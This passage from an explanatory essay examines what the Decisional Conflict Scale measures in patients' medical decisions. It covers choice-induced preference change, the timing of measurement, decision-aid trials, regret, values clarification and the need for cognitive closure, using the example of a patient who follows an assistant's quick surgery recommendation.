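Researchers have since found ways to study the effect of choosing without sorting people by their preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen really showed meaningless strings of letters, so the choice could not reveal what anyone liked. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer chose for them, their ratings did not change.

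Izuma and Murayama combined the four suitable studies they could find and estimated the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that this estimate was inflated by studies with no effect going unpublished.

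Choosing therefore changes preferences modestly. If DCS scores have a standard deviation of 18, a shift of 0.40 standard deviations would be about 7 points. This is only a rough guide for patients, because the experiments measured how much people liked things such as posters and holidays. The effect could be larger for medical decisions because they matter more, or smaller because patients may start with stronger preferences.

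### Growing surer before the choice

Festinger's theory is about what happens after a decision, but people also begin to favour one option while they are still deciding. In the 1990s, J. Edward Russo and colleagues had people compare two options, such as restaurants, by reading about one feature at a time. After each feature, participants said which option it favoured and which was ahead so far. They judged new information as more favourable to the leading option than people without a favourite did. Russo called this information distortion. Each favourable judgement strengthens the preference for the leading option, which then biases how people judge the next piece of information.

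Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) found a similar shift among students choosing between two job offers. As the students came to favour one offer, they rated its strengths as more attractive and more important than they had at the start, and played down the strengths of the other. This happened before they had committed to either offer. One explanation is that beliefs which fit together strengthen one another and weaken beliefs that conflict with them, until everything seems to support the same option.

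In a betting experiment summarised by Mad Barn, a horse-nutrition company, Brownstein, Read and Simon (2004) had people rate the horses in a simulated race three times before betting and once afterwards. Here too, people's ratings of the horse they eventually chose were already rising before the bet. Brown and Feinberg (2003), in *How Does Choice Distort Product Evaluations*, likewise found that people rate products more favourably when they expect to have to choose, and concluded that dissonance did not generally explain their results.

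A shift like this could improve several DCS subscores at once. Patients who adjust their priorities to fit the leading option will find it easy to say which benefits and risks matter most to them. If an assistant recommends surgery in its first sentence, as Dennis's more or less did, the patient has a leading option before seeing any of the evidence.

Some of the shift may come from real deliberation, though. Comparing two jobs can make a person realize how much she dislikes commuting, and she would be right to give commuting more weight. The ratings alone do not show whether she discovered a preference or adjusted one to suit the job she was leaning towards.

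### When do patients fill in the scale?

A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the patient had begun to lean towards an option, chosen one or already had the treatment. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies did not report this.

In the second part of the anniversary review, which covers 253 studies, Garvelink and colleagues conclude that scores were highest at the start and fell after people decided. Yet they also report that, among people who had received no decision support, scores tended to rise shortly after the decision, to above 37.4. With support, scores fell at first and then rose again or stayed the same beyond six months. These patterns come from studies of different people facing different decisions, so they can't show how one person's score changes, but they are evidence against assuming that choosing always brings relief.

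Second thoughts could explain an early rise. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an experiment by Walster on choices between jobs. Four minutes after choosing, people liked the chosen job less than before and the rejected one more, which Walster attributed to regret. After 15 minutes the pattern had reversed, and after 90 minutes the ratings had returned to their starting levels. A similar study of books found that people's preference for the chosen books stayed the same at every point up to half an hour. If patients go through a phase like Walster's, they could be at their most doubtful when they fill in a questionnaire on leaving the consulting room.

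A patient's score may also depend on whether she can still back out. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), photography students chose which of their prints to keep. Those who could still change their minds liked their prints less than those who could not, although students expected this option to make no difference. A patient who can cancel an operation might therefore report less satisfaction with her decision than one who has had it, even if both decided equally carefully.

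Some researchers give the scale after treatment has begun. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, gave it to 309 Chinese cancer patients up to three months after doctors fitted a device for delivering drugs into a vein. They interpret the scores as conflict that patients still felt, not as a memory of how they felt while deciding. By then the patients also knew whether the device was causing them problems, which may have affected their answers.

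### A fall of 46 points

Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, recorded an unusually large drop in the score. Their trial enrolled patients aged 70 or over with failing kidneys at two hospitals in Singapore. These patients can have dialysis, which does part of the kidneys' work, or conservative management, which relieves symptoms without dialysis. From age 75, dialysis adds little to survival and brings more time in hospital, so the choice depends heavily on what the patient values.

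All the patients had a counselling session scheduled for 45 minutes. For 52 of them, counsellors used the hospitals' standard materials, which covered two forms of dialysis and kidney transplants but left out conservative management. For the other 23, counsellors used a web-based decision aid that compared dialysis with conservative management, gave personal survival estimates and asked patients to rank what mattered to them. Patients completed the DCS before and after the session.

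| | Usual counselling | Counselling with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| Average score after | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Average fall in total score | 46.5 | 34.1 |
| Fall in informed subscore | 61.1 | 47.1 |
| Fall in uncertainty subscore | 67.2 | 32.6 |

After the researchers adjusted for the different starting scores and other characteristics, the aid made no difference to the total score. The adjusted effect was −0.05 points (95% confidence interval −2.57 to 2.47).

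Counselling may work so well that an aid has little to add. The patients had never had kidney counselling before, and a trained counsellor can explain a lot in 45 minutes. The 61-point fall in the informed subscore fits this explanation. But patients in usual care averaged 9.9 even though their session's materials omitted one of their main options. A patient gets about that score by strongly agreeing with ten of the 16 statements and agreeing with the rest.

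The scores may instead have fallen because patients had settled the matter. They arrived facing a frightening decision, and most of them probably left with a plan. The last four statements can't have been the main cause of the drop. Judging by the published subscores, the total without them would have fallen by about 47 points under usual counselling, almost exactly as much as it did with them. But relief at having a plan could also make people readier to agree that they know the risks and feel well supported.

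The uncertainty subscore gives this reading some support. After adjustment, patients who had used the aid scored 6.5 points higher on uncertainty than those who had not. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that the aid may have added uncertainty by introducing a fundamentally different option, while patients in usual care only had to choose a form of dialysis, a narrower and more familiar task. If so, patients in usual care were more certain partly because they had less to decide.

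The aid may also have affected what patients did. Those who received it were less likely to have started dialysis six months later (odds ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.99), though the difference was not significant before adjustment. If the trial had reported only the total DCS score, the aid would have seemed to do nothing for patients.

Both readings are probably partly right, but the trial can't show how much each contributed. It had no group without counselling and did not test participants' general knowledge of the treatments. The researchers also did not randomise patients. They recruited the usual-care group first and began recruiting the second group more than a year after they had finished recruiting the first. The trial also enrolled family caregivers, and the second group had only 37 participants (23 patients and 14 caregivers) instead of the planned 104. The researchers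 had designed the trial to detect a 7-point difference, which is about what choosing alone might produce if the laboratory estimate applies here.

### Designs that separate choosing from deliberating

Without a randomised control group, changes that would have happened anyway are easy to mistake for an effect of the aid. Reumkens, Tummers and colleagues (2018), in *Online decision support for persons having a genetic predisposition to cancer*, studied Dutch couples deciding how to have children when one partner carried a gene variant that predisposes people to cancer. People who started with high scores improved by 17 points after using an online aid, while those who started with low scores improved by only 4. The aid may have helped the most conflicted people most, but extreme scores also tend to move towards the average on a second measurement.

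A control group doesn't solve this problem if the aid leads more people to decide, because the group with the aid would then contain more settled patients and have a lower average score, whether or not anyone had deliberated better. Comparing only the patients who have decided could also mislead, because it sorts people by what they did after receiving the aid, much as Brehm sorted students by what they chose.

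Researchers can also ask patients to fill in the scale before they commit to a choice. This avoids changes in the score that follow the choice, but not those that come before it. A trial could also borrow the racetrack design by randomly assigning patients to complete the scale just before or just after telling the doctor their decision. The difference between the two groups would show how much committing lowers the score.

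Leaving out the last four statements makes decided and undecided patients easier to compare. Reumkens and colleagues reported a 12-item score because couples without a preferred option could not answer the other four. But answers to the remaining items also depend on whether people have settled on an option. Before using the aid, the 63 people who answered all 16 items averaged roughly 26 on the first 12, judging by the published averages, and the other 39 averaged about 50. Feeling informed may lead people to prefer an option, or the reverse may be true.

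Repeating the scale later shows whether an improvement lasts. In the Dutch study, the 12-item score fell from 35.5 to 25.3 immediately after the aid and was 26.3 at the two-week follow-up. The gain in knowledge lasted almost as well. However, on three questions about the chances of success and harm, the average number of correct answers rose from 0.72 to 1.63 and then fell to 1.08. At two weeks, people felt nearly as settled as they had right after the aid, although they had lost more than half of their gain in accurate expectations.

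A score that stays low doesn't rule out an effect of choosing. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot and colleagues, 2012) reports that choosing between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this, partly because the same people made the comparison choices three years later, when they may have chosen more or less consistently than on the first day. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singaporean experiment on choosing between faces, found no effect after two weeks. Until researchers know how long the effect lasts in patients, they can't assume it has worn off by the follow-up.

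Repeating the scale would be more informative if patients had to use their reasons before taking it again. A nurse could ask Dennis, some weeks before the operation, what he expects to be doing at work a year later, and then give him the scale again. If he had never thought about kneeling, his score might rise while he still had time to reconsider.

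## Should decision support aim to lower decisional conflict?

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2007 about whether decision support should aim to lower decisional conflict. A trial that counted every fall in the score as a benefit would have to count the nurse's question as a harm if it raised Dennis's score, even though the question gave him a chance to correct a mistake.

### The case for dropping the goal

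Decision aids are commonly judged by whether they reduce decisional conflict and whether they help patients clarify their values. In *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007) call the goal of reducing conflict "conceptually untenable" and would abandon it. They also doubt that existing aids can help patients clarify their values, and they want more research before anyone recommends values exercises as routine.

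*(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* summarises why Nelson and colleagues oppose the goal of lowering decisional conflict. They argue that conflict can lead people to deliberate and take more part in the decision, much as Janis and Mann expected of moderate stress, so the goal is mistaken in assuming that conflict always harms decisions. Feeling torn is a normal response to a complex choice with an uncertain outcome, so it makes little sense to treat it as a disorder. They think patients should hear instead that it is fine to be ambivalent about a decision that could change their life.

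Aiming to lower decisional conflict might favour a worse aid. Suppose 100 patients read an accurate aid about knee replacement. Eighty of them never kneel at work, and their scores fall by 5 points because the aid has answered their questions. The other 20 kneel for a living, and their scores rise by 20 points because of what the aid says about kneeling. The average change is zero. An aid that left kneeling out might have lowered all 100 scores by 5 points, and so would have looked better.

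In *Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making*, Andrew Vickers (2017) uses a moral dilemma to argue that thinking a hard choice through can lead to conflict and regret. In a famous dilemma of this sort, described by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. Someone who could give either answer without distress has probably missed something important. If Jim thinks about what each answer involves, he will be torn, and he may regret his decision for years even if it was right.

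The comparison fits regret better than it fits the DCS, which mainly measures certainty. Jim might be sure that he should save the nineteen and still be horrified. If he disagreed that the decision was easy but agreed with the other 15 statements, he would score 28, only 3 points more than Dennis.

*(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* also cites Vickers's concern that people may feel little regret because of a false belief or hope. If Dennis is still in pain after the operation but wrongly thinks he would be in a wheelchair without it, he will not regret having it.

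### When no option is best

Jim's case is extreme, but people can also stay torn over more ordinary choices without having made any mistake. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Her argument can be applied to Joan, who is torn between surgery and another year of exercises:

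1. Joan has thought carefully and can't say that either option is better for her.
2. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one of them would make it the better option.
3. The hospital finds a way to shorten the recovery from surgery by two days. Surgery is now slightly better than it was.
4. Joan still can't say that surgery is better than exercises.
5. So the two options were not equal to begin with.

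Chang calls such options "on a par". Some other philosophers think one option is better and Joan doesn't know which, in which case more thought or information might help. Others think the word "better" is too vague to settle a comparison this close.

On Chang's view, Joan would be mistaken to feel sure that she had found the better option. One question on the SURE test is whether patients feel sure about "the best choice for you", and if there is no best choice, the accurate answer is "no".

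Chang believes that people can settle a hard choice by committing to one of the options. If Joan resolves to put her health before her work, her decisional conflict may fall without new information or self-deception. But it would be wrong for a decision aid or an assistant to make her feel sure by suggesting that the facts had already settled the choice.

Nobody knows how many medical decisions are between options that are on a par. A doctor who sees only a high score can't tell whether the patient faces such a decision or has misunderstood one of the options. Chang's argument is therefore a reason not to expect low scores from everyone, but it doesn't settle whether many patients would benefit from help that lowers theirs.

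### The case for keeping the goal

The Ottawa group doesn't expect a decision aid to remove Joan's trade-off. It wants practitioners to address only the causes of conflict they can change. OHRI warns that practitioners tend to give too much factual information and too little help of other kinds. For example, if a patient is torn because her family is pressing her, another leaflet won't relieve that pressure.

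Much of Nelson and colleagues' objection does not apply to this narrower aim. An aid that corrects a misunderstanding or helps a patient resist pressure benefits her, and her conflict will often fall as a result. But trials commonly report the total score, which also falls when a patient overlooks a trade-off.

Decisional conflict can also be painful. Patients interviewed for *Cancer Patients’ Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making* feared making the wrong choice because they could not undo it, and they worried that the cancer would come back. They also expected to blame themselves if things went badly. Some wished that their clinicians had been more directive. Relieving this fear is worthwhile even if the patient makes the same decision.

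However, the wish for relief can lead to poor choices. According to Family Meeting Notes' *Ambivalence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a newsletter article about palliative care, ambivalent people want at least two things, a good result and an end to the ambivalence. Some choose an option merely to end the ambivalence, and so act against their values. A clinician who addresses the causes of the conflict makes such a choice less likely, whereas pressing for a quick decision may make it more likely. The patient will probably be relieved in both cases.

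Another reason to lower conflict is that people with high scores tend to put off decisions. In *Decisional support needed when facing tough decisions*, a survey of parents whose children had differences of sex development (conditions that affect the body's sexual characteristics), 12 of 34 scored above 37.5, the level associated with delay. Joan can afford to wait, but a patient with a fast-growing tumour can't, and she may be better off making a reasonably good decision soon than waiting for a perfect one.

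### Does conflict lead to regret?

Supporters of lowering decisional conflict also argue that such conflict can lead to regret, an argument made in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*.

Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, tested this link with 258 Canadian patients, each of whom had seen a different family doctor. Patients completed the DCS straight after the consultation. Two weeks later, researchers telephoned them and gave them the Decision Regret Scale, which has five statements, such as "It was the right decision" and "I regret the choice that was made". Scores run from 0 (no regret) to 100. These are the results for the 251 patients with a DCS score:

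| DCS score | Patients | No regret (0) | Mild regret (5 to 25) | Moderate to strong regret (30 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 201 | 97 (48%) | 87 (43%) | 17 (8%) |
| 25 or more | 50 | 11 (22%) | 28 (56%) | 11 (22%) |

Decisional conflict was the strongest predictor of regret the researchers found. After they adjusted for the patient's age and education and for the doctor's sex and experience, patients with high conflict had 3.42 times the odds of being in a higher regret category (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.52).

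The regret was mostly slight. A patient who gave the second most favourable answer to four statements and a neutral answer to the fifth would score 30, which counts as moderate regret. Of the 28 patients with moderate to strong regret, 17 had low DCS scores, because low scorers far outnumbered high scorers. If conflict caused regret, an aid that reduced the high scorers' rate of such regret to that of low scorers would have prevented about 7 of the 28 cases.

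It is far from certain that conflict was the cause. Patients filled in the DCS after making their decision, and the scale covers satisfaction with the decision. Someone who is already dissatisfied in the waiting room is unlikely to call the decision wise two weeks later, so the researchers partly measured the same thing twice.

The problem is worse when patients complete both scales together, because a bad mood that day can affect all the answers. Guo and colleagues, who surveyed cancer patients this way, warn that the scales' shared method and overlapping content may explain part of the strong association they found. They think the uncertainty and effective decision subscales overlap most with regret. In *Decision regret related to urinary diversion choices after cystectomy*, a study of 112 Chinese patients with bladder cancer, conflict and regret had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounted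 for about half of the variation in the other. Yet low conflict did not rule out regret, since 61% of the patients had a regret score of 25 or more even though their average DCS score was only 20.

Hard decisions may also cause both feelings. In the Canadian study, the patients with the most regret most often mentioned decisions such as referral to a surgeon, treatment to relieve pressure in the spine, and starting or continuing medication. Those with the least regret mentioned pregnancy care and annual check-ups. Even well-advised patients can worry before a decision about their spine and be disappointed afterwards. Becerra-Perez and colleagues considered whether each decision was about diagnosis, treatment or follow-up, but these categories are too broad to show how hard the decision was.

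Trained coders also used recordings of the consultations to rate how far each doctor did 12 things that involve a patient in a decision, a measure that did not depend on the patients' feelings. Patients whose doctors got higher ratings had neither more nor less regret than the rest (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.75). The average rating was 25 out of 100, so the study contained few examples of doctors involving patients well, and its result doesn't mean that involving them is useless.

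Randomised trials provide a better test, because an aid that prevents regret by lowering conflict should lower both. Two trials show that regret can fall without an extra fall in conflict. In one, with 156 men who had prostate cancer, an exercise for clarifying values reduced regret a year after treatment, but conflict had fallen whether or not the men did it. In the other, with 1,000 people expecting or planning a child, such an exercise reduced regret and made people clearer about their values without changing their overall conflict.

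Patients can also regret a good decision. Selby, Aquina and Pawlik (2020), in *When a Patient Regrets Having Undergone a Carefully and Jointly Considered Treatment*, discuss a woman who has a breast removed to avoid radiotherapy and later wishes she had chosen the smaller operation with radiotherapy. They advise her doctor to reflect on how the two of them reached the decision, rather than conclude that shared decision making has failed. Regretting how one decided is different from regretting the option or the outcome, but the regret scale mixes them. One of its statements is about whether the choice did the patient "a lot of harm", which depends partly on luck.

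### What values exercises change

If both conflict and regret are uncertain guides, researchers can check whether patients choose options that match their values. The best evidence comes from *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 articles about randomised trials of values clarification methods. The review included only explicit methods, in which patients do more than think about what matters to them, for example by filling in a worksheet.

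In the 14 trials with complete data, explicit methods lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.29) compared with no method or mere encouragement. That would be less than 4 points if the standard deviation were 18. In 11 trials, they also reduced the share of people whose choice went against their stated values by 4 percentage points (2 to 6), so about 25 people would have to use a method for one more to choose in line with their values. Both effects are small and in the direction that supporters of lowering decisional conflict would hope for.

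Which method was best depended on the measure. Multicriteria decision analysis produced more matching choices than the other methods (p = 0.01). The test for a difference in conflict between methods gave a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold, and Witteman and colleagues treat this as no difference.

The contrast is clearest in experiments that Witteman and others published in 2020, in which adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. The table shows how four methods compared with controls:

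| Method | What the person does | Match between values and choice | Decisional conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists or rates the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No change | Lower |
| Rating scales | Marks how important each feature is | No change | Lower |
| Allocation of points | Divides a fixed number of points between the features | Better | Lower |
| Decision analysis | Rates the features, after which a model calculates how well each option fits | Better | Lower, where measured |

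Researchers who had measured only decisional conflict would have called all four methods successful. Conflict may have fallen more with some methods than with others, but that difference would not have shown whether people's choices matched their values, because the DCS does not compare the two. After rating ten features on a slider, a patient will naturally feel clearer about what matters to her, but to choose well she still has to work out for herself which option gives her more of it.

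Decision analysis does the step for her. Suppose Dennis rates how much three things matter to him, and experts score how well each option provides them, all from 0 to 10:

| What matters | Dennis's rating | Surgery | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from pain | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Avoiding complications | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Being able to kneel at work | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The model multiplies each rating by the option's score and adds up the results. Surgery gets (9 × 8) + (3 × 5) + (8 × 2) = 103, and exercises get 120, so exercises fit Dennis's values better. Without the row about kneeling, surgery would score 87 and exercises 72. Witteman and colleagues warn that patients may be unable to add features to a ready-made list. If nobody had thought of kneeling, Dennis would have chosen surgery, and researchers would have recorded his choice as matching his values.

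The measure is also somewhat circular. Decision analysis shows people which option fits their ratings, and researchers then count how many people chose it. Some participants may simply have followed the result, much as Dennis followed his assistant. Many trials also did not measure knowledge, so the reviewers could not tell whether people's stated values were informed. Only about half of the trials involved real decisions.

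Even so, helping people make choices that match their values is closer to the purpose of a decision aid than lowering conflict is, and researchers measure that match much less often. Of the 43 trials in the review, 29 measured conflict or one of its subscales, and only 12 measured the match between values and choice.

A trial that relied on decisional conflict scores could also overlook useful effects. In a trial with 710 pregnant women deciding about prenatal tests, a programme with a values exercise increased knowledge, led to more informed choices and reduced the use of invasive tests, but did not change conflict scores. In another trial, 99 people with advanced cancer of the digestive system talked about what mattered to them. They communicated better about their future care but were also more distressed. Their conflict scores did not change, so the scale did not detect the benefit or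 the harm.

### Ways to use the scale without chasing a low score

One compromise is to use the subscales to find out what kind of help a patient needs. If she has a high informed subscore, which means she feels uninformed, she gets information. If only her uncertainty subscore is high, more facts may be of little use. In the survey of parents, the 11 who were still facing a decision averaged between 24 and 27 on feeling uninformed, unclear and unsupported, but 44 on uncertainty. One would expect this pattern if the decision itself were hard, although 11 parents are too few to establish it.

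This approach works only if the subscales measure different things, and in the Canadian survey by Naye and colleagues they barely did. It also depends on patients noticing what they lack, and Dennis did not notice.

Researchers could also accept a rise in conflict when there is a good reason for it. In the Singaporean kidney trial by Ozdemir and colleagues, patients who used the aid were more uncertain after statistical adjustment, perhaps because they had learned of another option. Researchers could decide before a trial that higher uncertainty will not count against an aid if knowledge also improves. They would still need to follow patients long enough to see whether the uncertainty ended, since months of worry could outweigh a slightly better choice.

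*(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research* suggests helping people to tolerate uncertainty or accept their decision. Joan might choose surgery and be at peace with her decision while remaining unsure that it was best. But acceptance is also a feeling, and a reassuring assistant could produce it as easily as it could produce certainty.

The international standards for decision aids have kept the goal but no longer rest on it alone. The review by Witteman and colleagues updates the standards' chapter on values clarification. It counts lower conflict as an improvement and recommends an explicit values method in every aid, adding that developers may wish to consider multicriteria decision analysis. For trials of these methods, it recommends four outcomes:

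- decisional conflict, measured before people decide, which avoids the fall that can follow a choice;
- the decision or intention, recorded when people make it;
- the match between values and choice, assessed once they have decided;
- regret, ideally after a long enough delay to capture lasting effects.

Witteman and colleagues add that researchers should not use the DCS's values clarity subscale to assess the match between people's values and their choice, because it measures only how clear people feel about those values. A trial that followed this advice would report both Dennis's low conflict score and the mismatch between surgery and his wish to keep kneeling at work, if someone had asked him about kneeling.

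## Why do quick answers appeal, and when do they end deliberation too early?

Nobody asked Dennis about kneeling, and after months of dread he wanted an answer rather than more to think about. Psychologists call this wish the need for cognitive closure. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, describe it as both a trait, which is stronger in some people than in others, and a state, which circumstances can raise in almost anyone for a while.

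*The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (Kruglanski, 2004) attributes the need for closure to the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of not having one. Time pressure raises the need because people with an answer can act before the deadline. Noise, tiredness, alcohol and boredom raise it because they make further thinking unpleasant. It falls when people expect to have to justify their judgement, fear a serious mistake, or enjoy the problem. A patient who reads about treatments late at night, tired and in pain, has several reasons to want the matter settled.

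Wanting an answer is different from wanting a particular answer. A firm recommendation of either treatment would probably have relieved Dennis. People who hope for one result behave differently. Kruglanski cites experiments by Ditto and Lopez (1992) in which volunteers took a test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those whose result suggested they had the deficiency took longer to accept that the test was finished than those whose result suggested they didn't. Similarly, a patient who dreads surgery might keep questioning an assistant that recommends it, but stop at once if it recommends exercises.

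### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski and Webster trace the effects of the need for closure to two tendencies, urgency and permanence. Urgency leads people to "seize" on early information that could give them an answer. Permanence then leads them to "freeze" on that answer and resist anything that might reopen the question. The same need can therefore make people easy to persuade before they have an opinion and hard to persuade afterwards.

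Kruglanski describes a 1993 experiment on how the need for closure affects persuasion. Participants acted as jurors in a civil case between an airline and a lumber company. Half of them received a legal analysis that favoured one side, which gave them grounds for a firm opinion. Each participant then discussed the verdict with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and took the opposite side. To raise the need for closure, the researchers ran a noisy printer during some of the discussions. The noise made participants without the analysis move further towards their partner's view and stop arguing sooner, but it made those with the analysis harder to persuade.

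A second experiment, which used a questionnaire to measure the need for closure, suggests that saving effort doesn't fully explain why people stop early in a noisy room. Among participants who had the legal analysis, those with a high need for closure argued more with their partner than the others did, and arguing takes effort.

Dennis was like a juror without the analysis on the evening he asked the assistant, but by the time he sees his surgeon, he will be more like one who has read it.

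### Fewer looks and more confidence

In *What makes you so sure?* (1987), Mayseless and Kruglanski asked people to identify barely visible digits on a screen and let them look as often as they liked. They told some participants that people who form clear-cut opinions tend to be more intelligent and better at concentrating, promised others extra course credit for getting nine out of ten digits right, and gave the rest no special instructions. Participants who had heard the praise of clear-cut opinions took the fewest looks, and those working for credit took the most. The need for a clear answer made people more confident, even though they had looked less.

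Kruglanski's explanation is that people who think of fewer alternatives have less reason to doubt the one they choose. In another experiment, participants saw close-up photographs, taken from odd angles, of parts of everyday objects such as a comb. They listed everything each object might be, and those encouraged to form clear-cut opinions listed fewer possibilities.

A weakness of these experiments is that participants were told intelligent people hold firm opinions, which may have led them to exaggerate their confidence. But Kruglanski also reports higher confidence under time pressure, with background noise and during dull tasks, none of which involves praising firm opinions. If the same happens with patients, some could get a low DCS score partly because they had considered so little.

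In *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* (1996), Webster, Richter and Kruglanski studied a decision closer to a patient's by having psychology students act as personnel managers deciding whether to hire someone. Some students took part before or after an ordinary class, and others after a final exam. Before judging the candidate, they chose what to read from a list of documents, such as a CV and references, that showed the number of pages in each. The students tired by the exam asked for fewer pages, and their impressions depended more on what they learned first. Students who had to account for their judgement asked for more pages. Kruglanski's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much tiredness would shorten a patient's search.

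The need for closure also affects which questions people ask. In a 1988 experiment, Kruglanski and Mayseless asked participants to find out whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure preferred to ask about typical features of architects, such as creativity. Those who wanted to avoid closing too soon preferred questions that would distinguish an architect from, for example, a painter. A question about mathematical ability might do that, but one about creativity would not, because painters are creative too.

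Dennis could make the same mistake with a knee replacement. If he asks whether surgery relieves pain, an accurate "yes" will make him more confident, even though exercises also relieve pain. His work is more likely to come up if he asks what would make exercises the better choice for someone like him.

### Measuring the need for closure

Webster and Kruglanski published a 42-item questionnaire in 1994 to measure the need for closure as a trait. Its five parts cover a preference for order, a preference for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity, and closed-mindedness. The seven original decisiveness items turned out to measure how easily people decide more than how much they want to, so Roets and Van Hiel replaced them with six new ones in 2007.

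Roets and Van Hiel, in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, then shortened the scale using data from 1,584 people. They kept three statements from each part, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain" and "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved". People rate their agreement from 1 to 6. Cronbach's alpha was 0.87, and the scores of 93 people who answered again a month later correlated at 0.79 with their first scores. The short and full versions correlated at 0.95, but this overstates how closely they match because participants answered the 15 statements only once, as part of the full scale.

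*Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2025), a Peruvian study, describes another version of the scale, with seven items on urgency and seven on permanence. This split fits the theory more directly than the five parts do.

The full scale measures how people feel about uncertainty more than how they search. Roets and Van Hiel found that the general trait had a correlation of 0.77 with the statement about enjoying a clear and structured life and 0.74 with the one about disliking unpredictable situations. But its correlation with the reverse-scored statement about considering as many opinions as possible was −0.06, so people who disliked uncertainty were about as likely as anyone else to say that they considered many opinions. They may not notice when they stop early, or they may stop early only when they are tired or in a hurry.

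### Premature closure in diagnosis

A later test or an autopsy can prove a doctor's diagnosis wrong, but nobody can look up the right answer to a preference-sensitive decision and show that the patient stopped deliberating too soon.

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, hospitals' quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where possible. They judged seven errors to be nobody's fault and identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case. Organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors and problems in the doctor's thinking to 74%, so both contributed to nearly half.

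The most common single cause was premature closure, which here means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, so many of these doctors probably knew enough to think of the right diagnosis but had stopped looking for it.

The study can't show how risky it is to stop early, because it included only wrong diagnoses and left out doctors who settled just as quickly on the right one. People who review a case after learning how it ended may also find the missed diagnosis more obvious than it was at the time. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, warns about this hindsight bias. It puts typical estimates of diagnostic error at 10% to 15%, with lower rates in radiology (5%) than in emergency medicine (12%). These estimates cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how often premature closure occurs, but they suggest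 that most diagnoses are right. Doctors may well reach many of those by accepting the first explanation that fits.

### When is it too early to stop?

Kruglanski points out that thinking has no natural end, since people could always look for more information. People therefore need some degree of closed-mindedness to act at all. He cites a study in which shoppers in a simulated store repeatedly chose between brands of detergent or margarine. Many settled on a simple rule, such as going by price, and used it from then on, which is sensible when buying detergent.

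An early decision is premature if more searching would have had a fair chance of changing the choice and would have been worth its cost. In symbols, it is worth continuing when

*p* × *g* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the search leads to a better choice, *g* is how much better that choice would be, and *c* is the cost of the search. Suppose that half an hour of reading reviews would lead a gardener to better gloves half the time, but the better pair is worth only £1 more to him. The expected gain is 50p, so he may as well buy the first pair. A five-minute conversation about kneeling might change the treatment decision of only one patient in 20. But if the better treatment is worth £5,000 to that patient, the expected gain is £250.

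Expertise makes it reasonable to stop sooner. A surgeon who has examined thousands of knees has usually considered the likely explanations already, so another fact is less likely to change her diagnosis. But she can't know from that experience what Dennis does at work. The assistant didn't know either, and Dennis couldn't tell that from its confident answer.

This test depends on what a person could have found out, not on how long they took or how things turned out. Ruth and Dennis both decided in one evening, but only Dennis left out something that could easily have changed his choice. His decision was premature even if the operation goes well. Joan has already learned the relevant facts, so another month of reading would probably not help her. She could choose now without deciding too early, though she would still be unsure.

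People can't reliably apply the test to themselves. Kruglanski suggests that someone who stops early and someone who keeps searching may both feel they have considered about the right amount of information. Researchers could instead estimate how often a missing fact would matter by raising it with a random half of patients before they choose. If 60% of patients who weren't asked about their work chose surgery, compared with 45% of those who were, the question would have changed the choice of about 15 patients in 100, or more if some changed in the opposite direction. Asking patients only after they had chosen could underestimate the effect, because some would be reluctant to reconsider.

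### What assistants do to the search

An AI assistant makes it much easier to find out more. When a patient had to wait weeks to ask a specialist about kneeling, deciding without asking was sometimes reasonable. That is harder to justify now that asking takes a few seconds. But an assistant also makes it easier to get an answer to seize on.

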